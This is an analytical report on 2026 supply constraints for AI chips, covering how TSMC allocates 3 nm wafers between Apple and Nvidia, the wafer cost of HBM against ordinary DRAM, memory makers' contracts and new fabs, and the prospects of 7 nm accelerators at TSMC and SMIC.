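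Apple's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 9 percent to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 20 percent in 2025, and has probably fallen much further since. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, and it forecasts 44 percent growth, which would bring revenue to about $176 billion in 2026. If Apple spends $24 billion again, which would fit TSMC's nearly flat smartphone revenue, its share will be 14 percent. Kundojjala and colleagues still called Apple the largest customer in January 2026, but by March Patel was saying Nvidia had overtaken it.

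SemiAnalysis's forecasts of this change have changed quickly. In January, Kundojjala and colleagues expected Nvidia to pass Apple in 3 nm wafers by the last quarter of 2027. Two months later, Chiam and colleagues expected AI chips to take 86 percent of 3 nm output over the whole of 2027. That would leave at most 14 percent for Apple, so Nvidia would almost certainly pass Apple much sooner.

Kundojjala and colleagues don't think Apple's decline is permanent. They expect Apple to take 48 percent of N2 and its variant A16, which TSMC designed for data-centre chips and which phone makers will skip. They forecast that Apple will take 67 percent of the later A14 node, which suits both phones and data centres. If they are right, TSMC will need Apple again in a few years, which gives it a reason to keep Apple supplied now. Patel also doesn't expect TSMC to push Apple out, but he thinks TSMC could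 start asking Apple to reserve capacity two years ahead and pay for equipment in advance, as he says Nvidia, Amazon and Google already do.

### Could AI companies simply pay more?

Epoch AI argued that AI chip designers could outbid other customers for logic wafers, and they can afford to. NVIDIA told analysts that each gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems could bring it $40 billion in revenue. Using Patel's figure of 55,000 3 nm wafers per gigawatt, that is about $730,000 in revenue per wafer, and each wafer costs roughly $20,000. If TSMC doubled the price, a gigawatt of systems would cost $1.1 billion more to make, less than 3 percent of the revenue.

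Apple could also afford to pay double for wafers. A wafer holds about 700 phone processors, so the increase would add $29 to the cost of each phone. If an iPhone sells for roughly $900 on average, a wafer of its processors supports $630,000 of sales, not far below Nvidia's figure. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent and the iPhone's is 41.5 percent by Kundojjala and colleagues' estimate, so gross profit per wafer is about $545,000 for Nvidia and $260,000 for Apple. Nvidia would win an auction with no price limit, but the wafer price would have to rise more than tenfold before Apple's gross profit disappeared. Makers of cheaper phones or PCs would drop out much earlier.

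Google's experience is evidence that chip designers can't easily outbid others for wafers. If Patel is right, one of the world's richest companies couldn't get more than a few extra wafers for 2026, though he doesn't say whether Google offered a higher price. Epoch AI's argument works better over a year or more, when a designer can offer both money and an early commitment. Epoch AI claimed only that logic was easier to get than packaging or memory.

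TSMC raised its prices in 2026, but not enough to balance supply and demand. In *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'*, Uko (2026) described increases of 5 to 10 percent on nodes that bring in 74 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, and TechNode reported a rise of up to 15 percent at 3 nm. A 10 percent increase adds about $110 million to the cost of a gigawatt of Rubin systems, or 0.3 percent of Nvidia's revenue from those systems, which is too little to make Nvidia order less. In August Nvidia said that its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling in the next fiscal year, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70 percent. If the doubling refers to revenue, about 15 percent of demand would go unmet. In *'Remember his face'*, Shilov (2026) reports that Wei was still telling customers in December that TSMC had no extra wafers.

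TSMC has good reasons to ration wafers according to customers' commitments instead of charging as much as it can. A higher price wouldn't produce many more wafers for two or three years, and a customer that pays it today may be gone when a new fab opens. Suppose TSMC can sell a line's output at $20,000 a wafer for five years under contract, or at $30,000 for two years before demand collapses. For every wafer the line can make in a year, the contract brings in $100,000 and the higher price only $60,000. (These invented numbers ignore the chance of finding another buyer.) Very high prices would also encourage customers to fund a competitor's development. In June, Google was already considering Samsung for part of a future chip, according to *Google weighs Samsung's role in next AI chip as TSMC capacity tightens* (Li, 2026).

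The drawback is that wafers go to the companies that predicted their needs earliest, which aren't always those with the best use for them. Rationing also encourages customers to ask for more than they need, because they expect TSMC to cut their requests. Non-cancellable orders limit this by making it expensive to exaggerate.

### Moving wafers within one company's allocation

A designer that sells several kinds of chip can make more accelerators without taking wafers from another customer. It needs an accelerator design for the same node, and TSMC has to agree to change what the line makes.

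Nvidia's gaming GPUs are the obvious candidate for reallocation, since the current generation uses a 5 nm-class process, as Blackwell accelerators do. Nvidia doesn't publish how it divides its wafers. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026, but gaming's share of the wafers must be much larger than its share of revenue, because a gaming GPU sells for far less than an accelerator.

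Nvidia's gaming GPUs may use about as many wafers as its AI accelerators. If a wafer holds 150 working gaming GPUs and Nvidia sells each for $400 (both numbers are guesses), each wafer brings in $60,000. Nvidia's gaming revenue of $4.3 billion in the quarter to October 2025 would then have required about 72,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's accelerators used an average of 70,000 wafers a quarter in 2025. Even if the guesses are off by a factor of two, gaming used a substantial number of wafers that could in principle have made accelerators.

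However, Nvidia couldn't have used most of these wafers for AI chips in 2025, because AI chips, unlike gaming GPUs, need HBM and CoWoS, and both were nearly exhausted. The wafers also couldn't have made Rubins, which need 3 nm, only Blackwells. Nvidia doesn't appear to have abandoned its other products, since its revenue from outside data centres rose from about $6 billion to $8.2 billion in a year. Higher prices could account for some of that increase, so Nvidia may still have moved some wafers to AI chips.

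Amazon could switch 3 nm wafers between Graviton and Trainium more directly, because both are on the same node. But if TSMC allocated those wafers to Amazon because it values steady CPU demand, TSMC may object to their use for accelerators, and Patel doesn't say whether Amazon is free to switch. Amazon also needs CPUs to run alongside its accelerators. It can get more accelerators without using its own wafers by buying them from a company with a larger allocation. In August, NVIDIA announced that Amazon would install 2 million more NVIDIA GPUs by the middle of 2028.

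MediaTek is the clearest case of a phone chip company that can move into AI chips. TrendForce reports that MediaTek transferred some staff from phone processors to custom and car chips while reserving more wafers for Google's TPUs. If its phone customers order less, MediaTek could keep its 3 nm allocation and ask TSMC to make TPUs on the wafers it no longer needs for phone chips, provided that Google had the memory and packaging to go with them.

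## Turning ordinary memory production into memory for AI chips

Logic wafers that phone makers give up can be used for accelerators only if there is enough memory to go with them. AI chips used about nine tenths of the world's HBM in 2025, so taking the rest from other buyers would have added little. But HBM is a kind of DRAM, and its makers use the same wafer capacity for the ordinary DRAM in phones, PCs and servers. Kim Taewoo, an executive vice president at Samsung, expects HBM to take nearly 30 percent of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20 percent in 2026, according to a Reuters story that 卜 cites in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%*.

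If HBM takes 20 percent of DRAM wafers, switching all of them to HBM would multiply its output by five, according to the headroom formula. The practical limit is much lower because the servers that hold accelerators also need a lot of ordinary DRAM.

### From a DRAM wafer to an HBM stack

A DRAM chip stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. To make ordinary DRAM, the factory cuts the finished wafer into dies, tests them and mounts them in packages. For HBM, it also makes thousands of vertical connections through each die, then thins the dies and stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which links the stack to the accelerator.

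A wafer of HBM holds far fewer usable bits than a wafer of ordinary DRAM, partly because the dies are larger. Vertical connections and high-speed data circuits take up area that ordinary DRAM uses for storage. More of the dies also fail because they have to meet stricter speed requirements. Stacking then wastes some good dies, since a single bad joint can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 98 percent chance of joining correctly, about 78 percent of 12-layer stacks work, compared with 85 percent of 8-layer stacks.

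Together these effects give the number of ordinary bits that a factory gives up for each bit of HBM:

wafer ratio = area per bit, relative to ordinary DRAM × (ordinary die yield ÷ HBM die yield) ÷ stacking yield

Suppose, using invented numbers, that HBM needs twice the area per bit, that 95 percent of ordinary memory dies and 80 percent of HBM dies work, and that 78 percent of HBM stacks survive assembly. Each working bit of HBM then takes about three times as much wafer area as a working bit of ordinary memory.

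The real ratio is also about 3. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) puts it at 3 to 1 against DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory, and rising with each generation of HBM. In June 2026, S&P Global (2026) summarised remarks by Micron's operations head, who put the ratio above 3. Chiam and colleagues expected nearly 4 to 1 for HBM4, which Nvidia's Rubin uses, and more for its successor, HBM4E.

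HBM4 has twice as many data connections per stack as the previous generation, and Nvidia wants each of them to carry about 11 gigabits a second. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that memory makers were struggling to reach this speed at acceptable yields, and that Micron was behind its two competitors. But in June, Micron's managers said in *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* that HBM4 production was growing twice as fast as the previous generation's had and would reach mature yields much sooner. Better yields would lower the ratio. In the invented example, raising the success rate of each joint from 98 to 99.5 percent would cut it from 3 to 2.5.

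A memory maker can use most of the same machines for ordinary DRAM and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but HBM also needs extra tools to make the vertical connections between chips and separate lines to stack them. A company without enough stacking capacity can't make more HBM by producing more DRAM wafers. Micron is adding an HBM packaging plant in Singapore, which it expects to add meaningfully to its HBM supply from the first half of 2027.

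### What a fall in phone and PC sales would free

Chiam and colleagues estimated how much DRAM would become available in 2026 if shipments of consumer devices fell by 10, 25 or 50 percent. A 25 percent fall would free about 27.7 billion gigabits, equal to 7 percent of all DRAM demand that year and nearly 80 percent of HBM demand.

If a wafer can make three times as many ordinary bits as HBM bits, the wafers freed by a 25 percent cut would produce 9,230 million gigabits of HBM, or about a quarter of demand. The 80 percent figure compares ordinary bits with HBM bits, so it doesn't mean that the cut could nearly double the supply of HBM.

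| Cut in consumer shipments | DRAM freed, million gigabits | As a share of HBM demand, bit for bit | As HBM, at 3 to 1 | As HBM, at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 79% | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 55,390 | 158% | 53% | 40% |

The estimates agree fairly well with Kim's. If HBM makes up 9 percent of all DRAM bits and each HBM bit takes three times the wafer capacity of a bit of other DRAM, HBM uses about 23 percent of DRAM wafers.

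A Rubin GPU carries 288 GB of HBM, so at 4 to 1 the 25 percent case would provide HBM for about 3 million GPUs. Each GPU also needs ordinary memory, though. Chiam and colleagues give 1,536 GB for each Vera CPU, three times as much as for its predecessor, and one Vera serves two GPUs. Counting both kinds, a Rubin takes as much wafer capacity as 1,920 GB of ordinary DRAM:

288 × 4 + 1,536 ÷ 2 = 1,920

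That reduces the 3 million GPUs to 1.8 million, which is still well above the 0.7 million that TSMC could make from a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nm wafers. If a slump affected phones and PCs equally, and AI companies got all of the reallocated memory, they would probably run out of reallocated logic before memory.

They wouldn't get all of it. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15 percent and thought memory makers had already planned for the drop. They also expected growing demand for server memory to more than make up for weak consumer sales. According to the call transcript in 鲍's *美光电话会* (2026), Micron expected at the end of September that shipments of servers, many of which run ordinary software, would grow by a high-teens percentage in 2026, while phone and PC shipments might both fall by more than 10 percent.

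The lost phones were also mostly cheap ones, which contain less memory. This may explain a disagreement about how much DRAM consumers use. In the scenarios, the memory freed is proportional to the cut in consumer devices, so extending them to a 100 percent cut implies that these devices account for 28 percent of DRAM demand. Patel says consumer devices account for more than half of memory demand. Both could be right if the lost devices in the scenarios have about half the average memory, or if Patel is also counting flash storage.

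The difference changes the upper limit. If consumers use 28 percent of DRAM and gave up all of it, HBM supply could rise by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1, depending on the wafer ratio. If they use half, the factor is 2.4 to 2.9. Both ranges are far above the 1.11 from counting only existing HBM, but reaching them would mean that no phones or PCs were made.

### Why ordinary DRAM became the better business

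Until 2026 memory makers had a good reason to make more HBM, because it had higher profit margins. A simple rule shows when that reason disappears. If HBM takes three or four times the wafer capacity per bit, its price per bit has to be at least three or four times that of ordinary DRAM to bring in the same revenue per wafer. (It has to be higher still to cover the cost of stacking.)

In March 2026 Patel put the price of ordinary DRAM at about $12 a gigabyte, up from $3–4. A gigabyte is 8 gigabits. The broker Bernstein expects the price of HBM4 to double from 2026 to 2027, so the 2026 price in the table is half of Bernstein's 2027 forecast.

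| Price per gigabit | Before the rise | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | $0.38–0.50 | $1.50 |
| HBM price for equal revenue per wafer, at 3 to 1 | $1.10–1.50 | $4.50 |
| HBM price for equal revenue per wafer, at 4 to 1 | $1.50–2.00 | $6.00 |
| HBM4, under 2026 contracts | | about $2.00–2.50 |

At the old DRAM prices, HBM4 priced at $2 or more would have earned at least as much per wafer as ordinary memory. By March, it earned about half as much as ordinary memory, or less.

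HBM prices didn't keep up because the companies reset them less often. They usually renegotiate ordinary DRAM prices every quarter but set HBM prices for a year at a time, as 권 (2026) explains in *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM by December 2025. Its average DRAM price rose by more than 60 percent in the three months to May 2026 alone.

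The effect is visible in Micron's accounts. Its cloud memory unit, which includes HBM, had the highest gross margin of its four units in late 2025, but by the following spring the mobile and PC unit's was higher. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* gives operating margins for the summer, which, unlike gross margins, are calculated after subtracting costs such as research.

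| Micron unit | Gross margin, Sept–Nov 2025 | Gross margin, March–May 2026 | Operating margin, June–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory | 66% | 83% | 76% |
| Core data centre | 51% | 87% | 85% |
| Mobile and PC | 54% | 87% | 88% |
| Cars and embedded devices | 45% | 79% | 79% |

AI chip designers could pay enough to reverse this. Raising the price of HBM4 from $2.25 to $6 a gigabit would add about $8,600 to the cost of a Rubin GPU. Nvidia's estimate of $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt comes to roughly $114,000 for each GPU and its share of the system, so the increase would equal about 8 percent of that revenue. In 2026, the yearly contracts were a bigger obstacle than the designers' budgets.

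### What Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron did in 2026

Early in 2026, HBM was absorbing most of the industry's new DRAM capacity. By June this shift had partly reversed. Chiang (2026), in *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*, describes Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing the conversion of lines to HBM4 and giving more capacity to ordinary DRAM. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* that Samsung and SK Hynix were using additional or flexible capacity for server DDR5 and other ordinary memory, while maintaining the HBM volumes they had promised customers.

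Neither report gives a number of wafers, and the timing is a reason for some caution. The companies were about to negotiate HBM prices for 2027, so it helped them if buyers believed they might make something other than HBM. Li (2026), in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*, describes the DDR5 boom as leverage for raising HBM4 prices. But SK Hynix also had a financial motive to actually switch. According to Han (2026), in *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share*, its focus on HBM had left it with less to gain from rising DRAM prices than its competitors had.

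The negotiations favoured the memory makers. SK Hynix told investors it had settled volumes and prices for 2027 with its main customers, and Samsung said its 2027 supply had sold out at the prices it wanted, 권 reports. Micron had contracts for most of its supply by the end of September. The research firm TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121 percent in 2027, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). Part of the increase comes from a shift towards HBM4, which costs more than older types.

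Bernstein forecasts an HBM4 price of $4 to $5 a gigabit, and TrendForce forecasts $3 to $5.50. By the rule above, $4.50, the middle of Bernstein's range, would match ordinary DRAM at its March 2026 price if the wafer ratio is 3 to 1, but fall short if it is 4 to 1. Ordinary DRAM has also become more expensive since March. This fits Micron's statement that the new HBM prices would narrow the gap in margins, which implies that they won't close it.

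Even so, the memory makers plan to make much more HBM. Seoul Economic Daily puts Samsung's HBM production at about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027. The increase of 840,000 wafers a year would be enough for nearly 5 gigawatts of Rubin systems, by Patel's figure of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt. Some of these wafers may come from new capacity rather than from ordinary DRAM. Analysts expect Samsung to expand production on its newest DRAM process for HBM4 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*).

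If Kim is right about the industry as a whole, ordinary DRAM's share of wafers will fall from 80 to 70 percent in 2027. That would leave an eighth fewer wafers for other products, unless total capacity grew by a seventh. These shares already account for the large wafer area that HBM uses, so 卜 counts it twice in suggesting that the cut could be two or three times as large as the change in share.

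Micron also reduced its consumer business. In December 2025 it said it would stop selling memory under its Crucial brand, which people bought to upgrade their own PCs. It continued to supply phone and PC manufacturers, but in the summer of 2026 its mobile and PC unit was the only one of its four business units to ship less memory than in the previous quarter, even though it had the highest margin. But Micron also began making DDR4, an older type of DRAM, at its Virginia plant for cars, medical devices and other products that still depend on it.

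### Contracts that keep memory where it is

Long contracts now limit how much DRAM production Micron can shift between ordinary memory and memory for AI chips. By June it had signed 16 "strategic customer agreements". Those with data-centre and consumer customers generally run to the end of 2030, and those with the car industry run for three years. Together, the agreements cover about 20 percent of its DRAM volume and a third of its flash memory volume from 2026 to 2030. They are "take-or-pay", so customers have to pay for the agreed volume even if they no longer want it. The largest agreements cap the price of existing products at the mid-2026 market level and also set a minimum price.

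鲍 reports that by the end of September Micron had 26 agreements worth at least $150 billion in total. Customers had also promised $32 billion in deposits and other financial commitments. Counting all its contracts, Micron had committed more than 75 percent of its 2027 output.

Some of these agreements are with companies that make cars and consumer devices. A phone maker with such a contract keeps its memory even if an AI company later offers twice the price, unless the phone maker agrees to give some up. Three months before 2027 began, less than a quarter of Micron's output for that year was still open to reallocation, and AI companies were already competing for it.

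AI companies have also tried to get memory by paying for new capacity. According to Epoch AI, major customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines at SK Hynix and to buy the EUV machines for them. New lines would increase supply without taking DRAM from other buyers, but much later than reallocating existing capacity would.

### What phone and PC makers paid

In March Patel estimated how the price rise would affect the iPhone, which has about 12 GB of DRAM. At $12 a gigabyte, Apple's cost per phone would rise by roughly $100, or about $150 including the increase in flash storage prices. That is five times what Apple would pay if TSMC doubled its price for phone processors. Patel expected the rise to reach Apple late, because its memory contracts last between three months and a year. Makers of cheap phones had fewer such contracts and smaller margins to absorb the cost.

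Revenue from Micron's mobile and PC unit rose from about $7.7 billion in the three months to February 2026 to $13.1 billion in the three months to early September, according to its June call and 박 (2026), *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. The unit's memory shipments fell in each of the two quarters after February, so the average price its customers paid must have risen by more than 70 percent in half a year. Part of the increase came from selling more expensive products, such as memory for high-end phones.

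Prices were still rising at the end of the year, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary DRAM.

| Quarter | Forecast price rise |
|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% |

Compounded, these forecasts imply that prices at the end of 2027 will be 19 to 51 percent higher than in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung was reportedly asking for more than the forecast. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) says that HBM and server memory led the increase. Bernstein expects DRAM prices to peak within a year and fall gradually from 2028, partly because some phone and PC makers have cut production plans.

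Cloud companies are paying these prices too. In March Patel said that memory would take about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026. By August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) put the figure at 47 percent for the major cloud companies, rising to 68 percent in 2027. It also forecast that their total capital spending would grow by 50 percent in 2027. Together, these forecasts imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the cloud companies' plans to install many more accelerators. The 68 percent is probably too high, unless memory prices force the companies to scale back some of those plans.

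### Why other fabs can't quickly make DRAM

Memory makers could in principle get more DRAM by using fabs that now make something else, but those fabs have different tools. A DRAM fab has to make billions of deep, narrow capacitors, which ordinary logic chips don't have. A logic fab has more equipment for making fast transistors and many layers of wiring. NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives, stacks hundreds of layers of cells, so a NAND fab needs a lot of equipment for depositing films and etching very deep holes. A NAND fab doesn't need the EUV machines that the newest DRAM requires.

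A DRAM maker can reuse its cleanroom, and cleanroom space is what it lacks most. According to Patel, memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for three or four years, and the fabs they have now started take about two years to build.

Micron therefore bought an existing fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from a company that made older kinds of chips. In June 2026 it expected to ship meaningful volumes from there in mid-2027, a quarter earlier than first planned. So even with an existing building, Micron needed at least a year to replace the tools and start production. The table lists the dates Micron gave for its DRAM projects on its June and September calls.

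| Micron DRAM site | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Tongluo, existing fab | Meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, first fab | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second fab | First wafers in late 2028 |
| Japan, expansion | First output in late 2028 |
| New York, first fab | First wafers in 2030 |

A new fab usually takes several quarters after its first wafers to add much to supply, so Tongluo should help sooner than the first Idaho fab, although both have the same date.

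Micron also says that memory makers are moving cleanroom space from NAND to DRAM. This leaves less space for making NAND, the flash storage that AI companies need for their data centres. In the summer of 2026, data-centre drives brought in more than two thirds of Micron's NAND revenue.

Most of the extra DRAM in 2026 came from better processes in existing fabs, which fit more bits on each wafer. Micron expected the industry to ship roughly 25 percent more bits than in 2025. With demand at about 396 billion gigabits, that is about 79 billion more, which exceeds what consumers would free by halving their purchases. Memory makers can direct this growth to HBM without reducing anyone's supply, although phone and PC makers also want some of it.

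### Accelerators without HBM

Another way around the HBM shortage would be to build accelerators that use ordinary DRAM. Each wafer would then provide three or four times as many bits, and the memory chips would not need to be stacked. In his March interview with Patel, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that such accelerators might suit AI agents that work alone for hours, since nobody is waiting for each reply.

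Dylan Patel's objection is that an accelerator needs fast memory more than it needs a lot of memory. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's parameters and its record of the conversation so far. All of that data enters through the edges of the die, where space is limited. A stack of HBM4 takes up about 13 mm of edge and has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 gigabits a second. DDR5 fits only 64 to 128 connections into the same length, at about 8 gigabits a second each:

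HBM4: 2,048 × 10 ÷ 8 = 2,560 gigabytes a second

DDR5: 128 × 8 ÷ 8 = 128 gigabytes a second

HBM4 is therefore 20 times as fast as DDR5 for the same length of chip edge, or 40 times as fast if DDR5 uses the narrower connection. For example, a chip that has room for eight stacks and must read 200 GB for each step could take about 100 steps a second with HBM4 and about five with DDR5. More memory capacity would let the chip serve more users in each step, but each user adds another conversation to read, so the extra capacity would make up for only some of the lost speed.

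Most of the chip's computing circuits would sit idle. This is a serious drawback when 3 nm wafers are scarce too, because the design would save HBM by wasting logic. Smaller dies would help a little, since cutting a maximum-size die into quarters doubles the total edge length, but the gap in speed is at least twentyfold.

Patel also doubts that customers want slow models. He estimates that Anthropic could cut its prices by a factor of four or five by running its models at half speed on the HBM chips it already has. Anthropic hasn't done this, which he takes as a sign of weak demand. This part of his argument is less convincing, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both sold delayed processing at half price, so some customers are willing to wait. But his point does show that AI companies can offer cheap, slow service without a new kind of chip.

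Some chip designers have chosen cheaper memory for particular jobs. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards. Nvidia designed it for reading long prompts, which needs a lot of computation but less memory speed. GPUs with HBM would still write the replies. The following month Qualcomm announced the AI200, with 768 GB of the low-power DRAM found in phones, and Intel announced a GPU called Crescent Island with 160 GB of it. All three are for running models rather than training them. They avoid the HBM shortage, but they compete with phones, PCs and games consoles for ordinary DRAM.

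A less drastic change would be to keep HBM but use less of it per chip. 박 reports that designers of GPUs and other accelerators are considering stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for 2027. An 8-layer stack would have the same number of connections, so it could be just as fast, but it would hold a third less data. The same supply of DRAM dies would make 50 percent more stacks, or slightly more if shorter stacks fail less often. TrendForce expects the shorter stacks to cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte, because each one still needs a base die.

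If every designer made this change and had enough logic and packaging, the gain would be about as large as memory makers could get by turning half of consumers' DRAM into HBM. Each accelerator would have less memory, so large models would have to spread across more of them. But Patel notes that many GPUs don't fill their memory, and for those the loss would be small.

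## Older 7 nm lines, and spare capacity at Samsung and Intel

Besides its 3 nm and 5 nm lines, TSMC has large 7 nm lines, where it made Nvidia's A100, and Samsung and Intel have their own advanced fabs. If logic wafers are the scarce input, any of these could in principle add to the supply of AI chips without a new building.

### A new accelerator on 7 nm

In the March 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chipmakers could go back to 7 nm if EUV machines ran short. A 7 nm process doesn't need EUV, because older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print the same features by exposing a layer several times. Patel supposed that TSMC could make roughly 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, about as many as at 3 nm, and that each 7 nm wafer would provide half as much computing power. In 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second and the B100, a Blackwell GPU, performs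 a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of that threefold gain came from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy.

A 7 nm-class process has roughly half the transistor density of TSMC's N3P, a 3 nm process. Epoch AI gives 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P and 113 million for N+3, the most advanced process in mass production at the Chinese foundry SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a phone with an N+3 processor and concluded in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm process, a refined version of its 7 nm process.

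Dwarkesh Patel's figure of "another fifty or hundred gigawatts" is too optimistic, though. A gigawatt of Rubin systems requires 55,000 3 nm wafers, so 150,000 wafers a month at half the density would be equivalent to about 16 gigawatts a year. At that rate, reaching his figure would take three to six years.

Dylan Patel replied that this might happen if computing became valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power, but was unlikely on a large scale. He thought the comparison in 16-bit arithmetic was unfair. It understates how much the newer chips have improved, because Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers, Hopper for 8-bit and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit, and shorter numbers need less circuitry per operation. But the number format is a design choice, so a new 7 nm chip could use 4-bit numbers too.

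His main objection was that chips with fewer transistors have to send more data to each other, and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips. AI companies split large models across many GPUs (DeepSeek used 160 for its production service), and with half as many transistors on each die, a model needs about twice as many dies. As an example, he compared Hopper with Blackwell on two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5. When each user gets 100 tokens a second, Blackwell's performance is about 20 times Hopper's, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

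This example is weak evidence of the value of a newer node, because TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on nearly the same process. Most of the 20-fold gain came from system design, such as the network that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in a rack. A 7 nm chip could have some of the same features. Patel said that other features couldn't move to 7 nm, but didn't specify which. He also argued that any packaging method that works for 7 nm chips would probably work for 3 nm chips too. That is true, but it matters only if a designer can get 3 nm wafers. Once TSMC has sold them all, the designer may have no way to make an accelerator except at 7 nm.

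The shortage of other inputs is a better reason for doubt. A 7 nm accelerator also needs HBM and advanced packaging, and using them for 7 nm chips reduces total computing if they would otherwise have gone into 3 nm chips. The older chips also need more power. TSMC has advertised power savings of roughly 30 percent at the same speed for each step, from 7 to 5 nm and from 5 to 3 nm, so 7 nm logic would use about twice as much electricity as 3 nm logic for the same work, before counting the extra links between chips. The proposal makes sense only if logic wafers are in short supply and memory, packaging and electricity are not.

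### How full TSMC's 7 nm lines are

TSMC had spare capacity at these nodes until recently. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026) summarises an interview with an industry expert about Fab 15B in Taichung, which runs 5, 6 and 7 nm processes. For a long time the fab ran at about 70 percent of capacity. Since the end of 2025 it has been full, producing 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day, or 135,000 to 150,000 a month.

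If that is its full capacity, capacity for about 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month was idle before. At half the density of 3 nm, that idle capacity could have produced enough chips each year to do the work of 4 to 5 gigawatts of Rubin systems. But in 2025, most of the extra dies would have gone unused because packaging and memory were in short supply.

It isn't clear what filled the fab. The expert saw a marked rise in demand for 6 and 7 nm chips and suggested that it might come from Bitcoin mining, cars or consumer electronics. But going from 70 percent full to completely full would mean 43 percent more wafers, and TSMC's 7 nm revenue, estimated from the node's share, rose only from about $4.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion a year later. Much of the added work was therefore probably something other than 6 and 7 nm chips. Global Semi Research notes that Fab 15B has taken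 over some late process steps for chips from other fabs, using equipment that the 5 and 3 nm processes share.

The 7 nm lines also have regular customers. TSMC lists phones, consumer electronics and high-performance computing among the uses of its 6 nm process. To get these wafers, AI companies would have to outbid the current buyers, as at 3 nm, and each wafer would give them half as many transistors.

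TSMC has chosen to convert some of the space to newer processes. At Fab 15B it is installing 3 nm equipment for 25,000 wafers a month, which the expert expected to take about a year. Rißka reports in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that the company plans to upgrade lines older than 5 nm to at least the 5 nm class. Designing a 7 nm accelerator would also take a year or more, and after a similar wait a refitted line can make twice as many transistors per wafer as a 7 nm line, for chips that already exist, such as Rubin. Keeping the line at 7 nm is better for AI only if TSMC can't get the EUV machines for the upgrade, which is the case Dwarkesh Patel was considering.

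### Phone chips and AI chips at SMIC

Chinese companies can't buy EUV machines, so they already make AI chips on 7 nm-class lines. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators and Kirin phone processors. By Epoch AI's figures, the Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion, nearly seven times as many. The B300 has about twice the area of computing dies, so it performs roughly three times as many operations per square millimetre, and it is only a 5 nm-class chip. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's design, so Nvidia could probably do better on the same process, but the comparison still makes Dwarkesh Patel's 50 percent reduction look optimistic.

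Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks with optical connections. Huawei would need about 490 Ascend 950s to match the rated performance of a rack of 72 B300s, and the larger system would require more communication between chips and more complicated software.

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ widely. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give what they call a conservative monthly figure for SMIC alone in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the whole country, presumably also per month. A Morgan Stanley estimate, reported in Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, covers only wafers for AI chips, mainly Ascends.

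| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Reuters | All of China, advanced chips | under 20,000 in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| Wccftech | SMIC, mainly for Ascends | 7,000 in 2025 |

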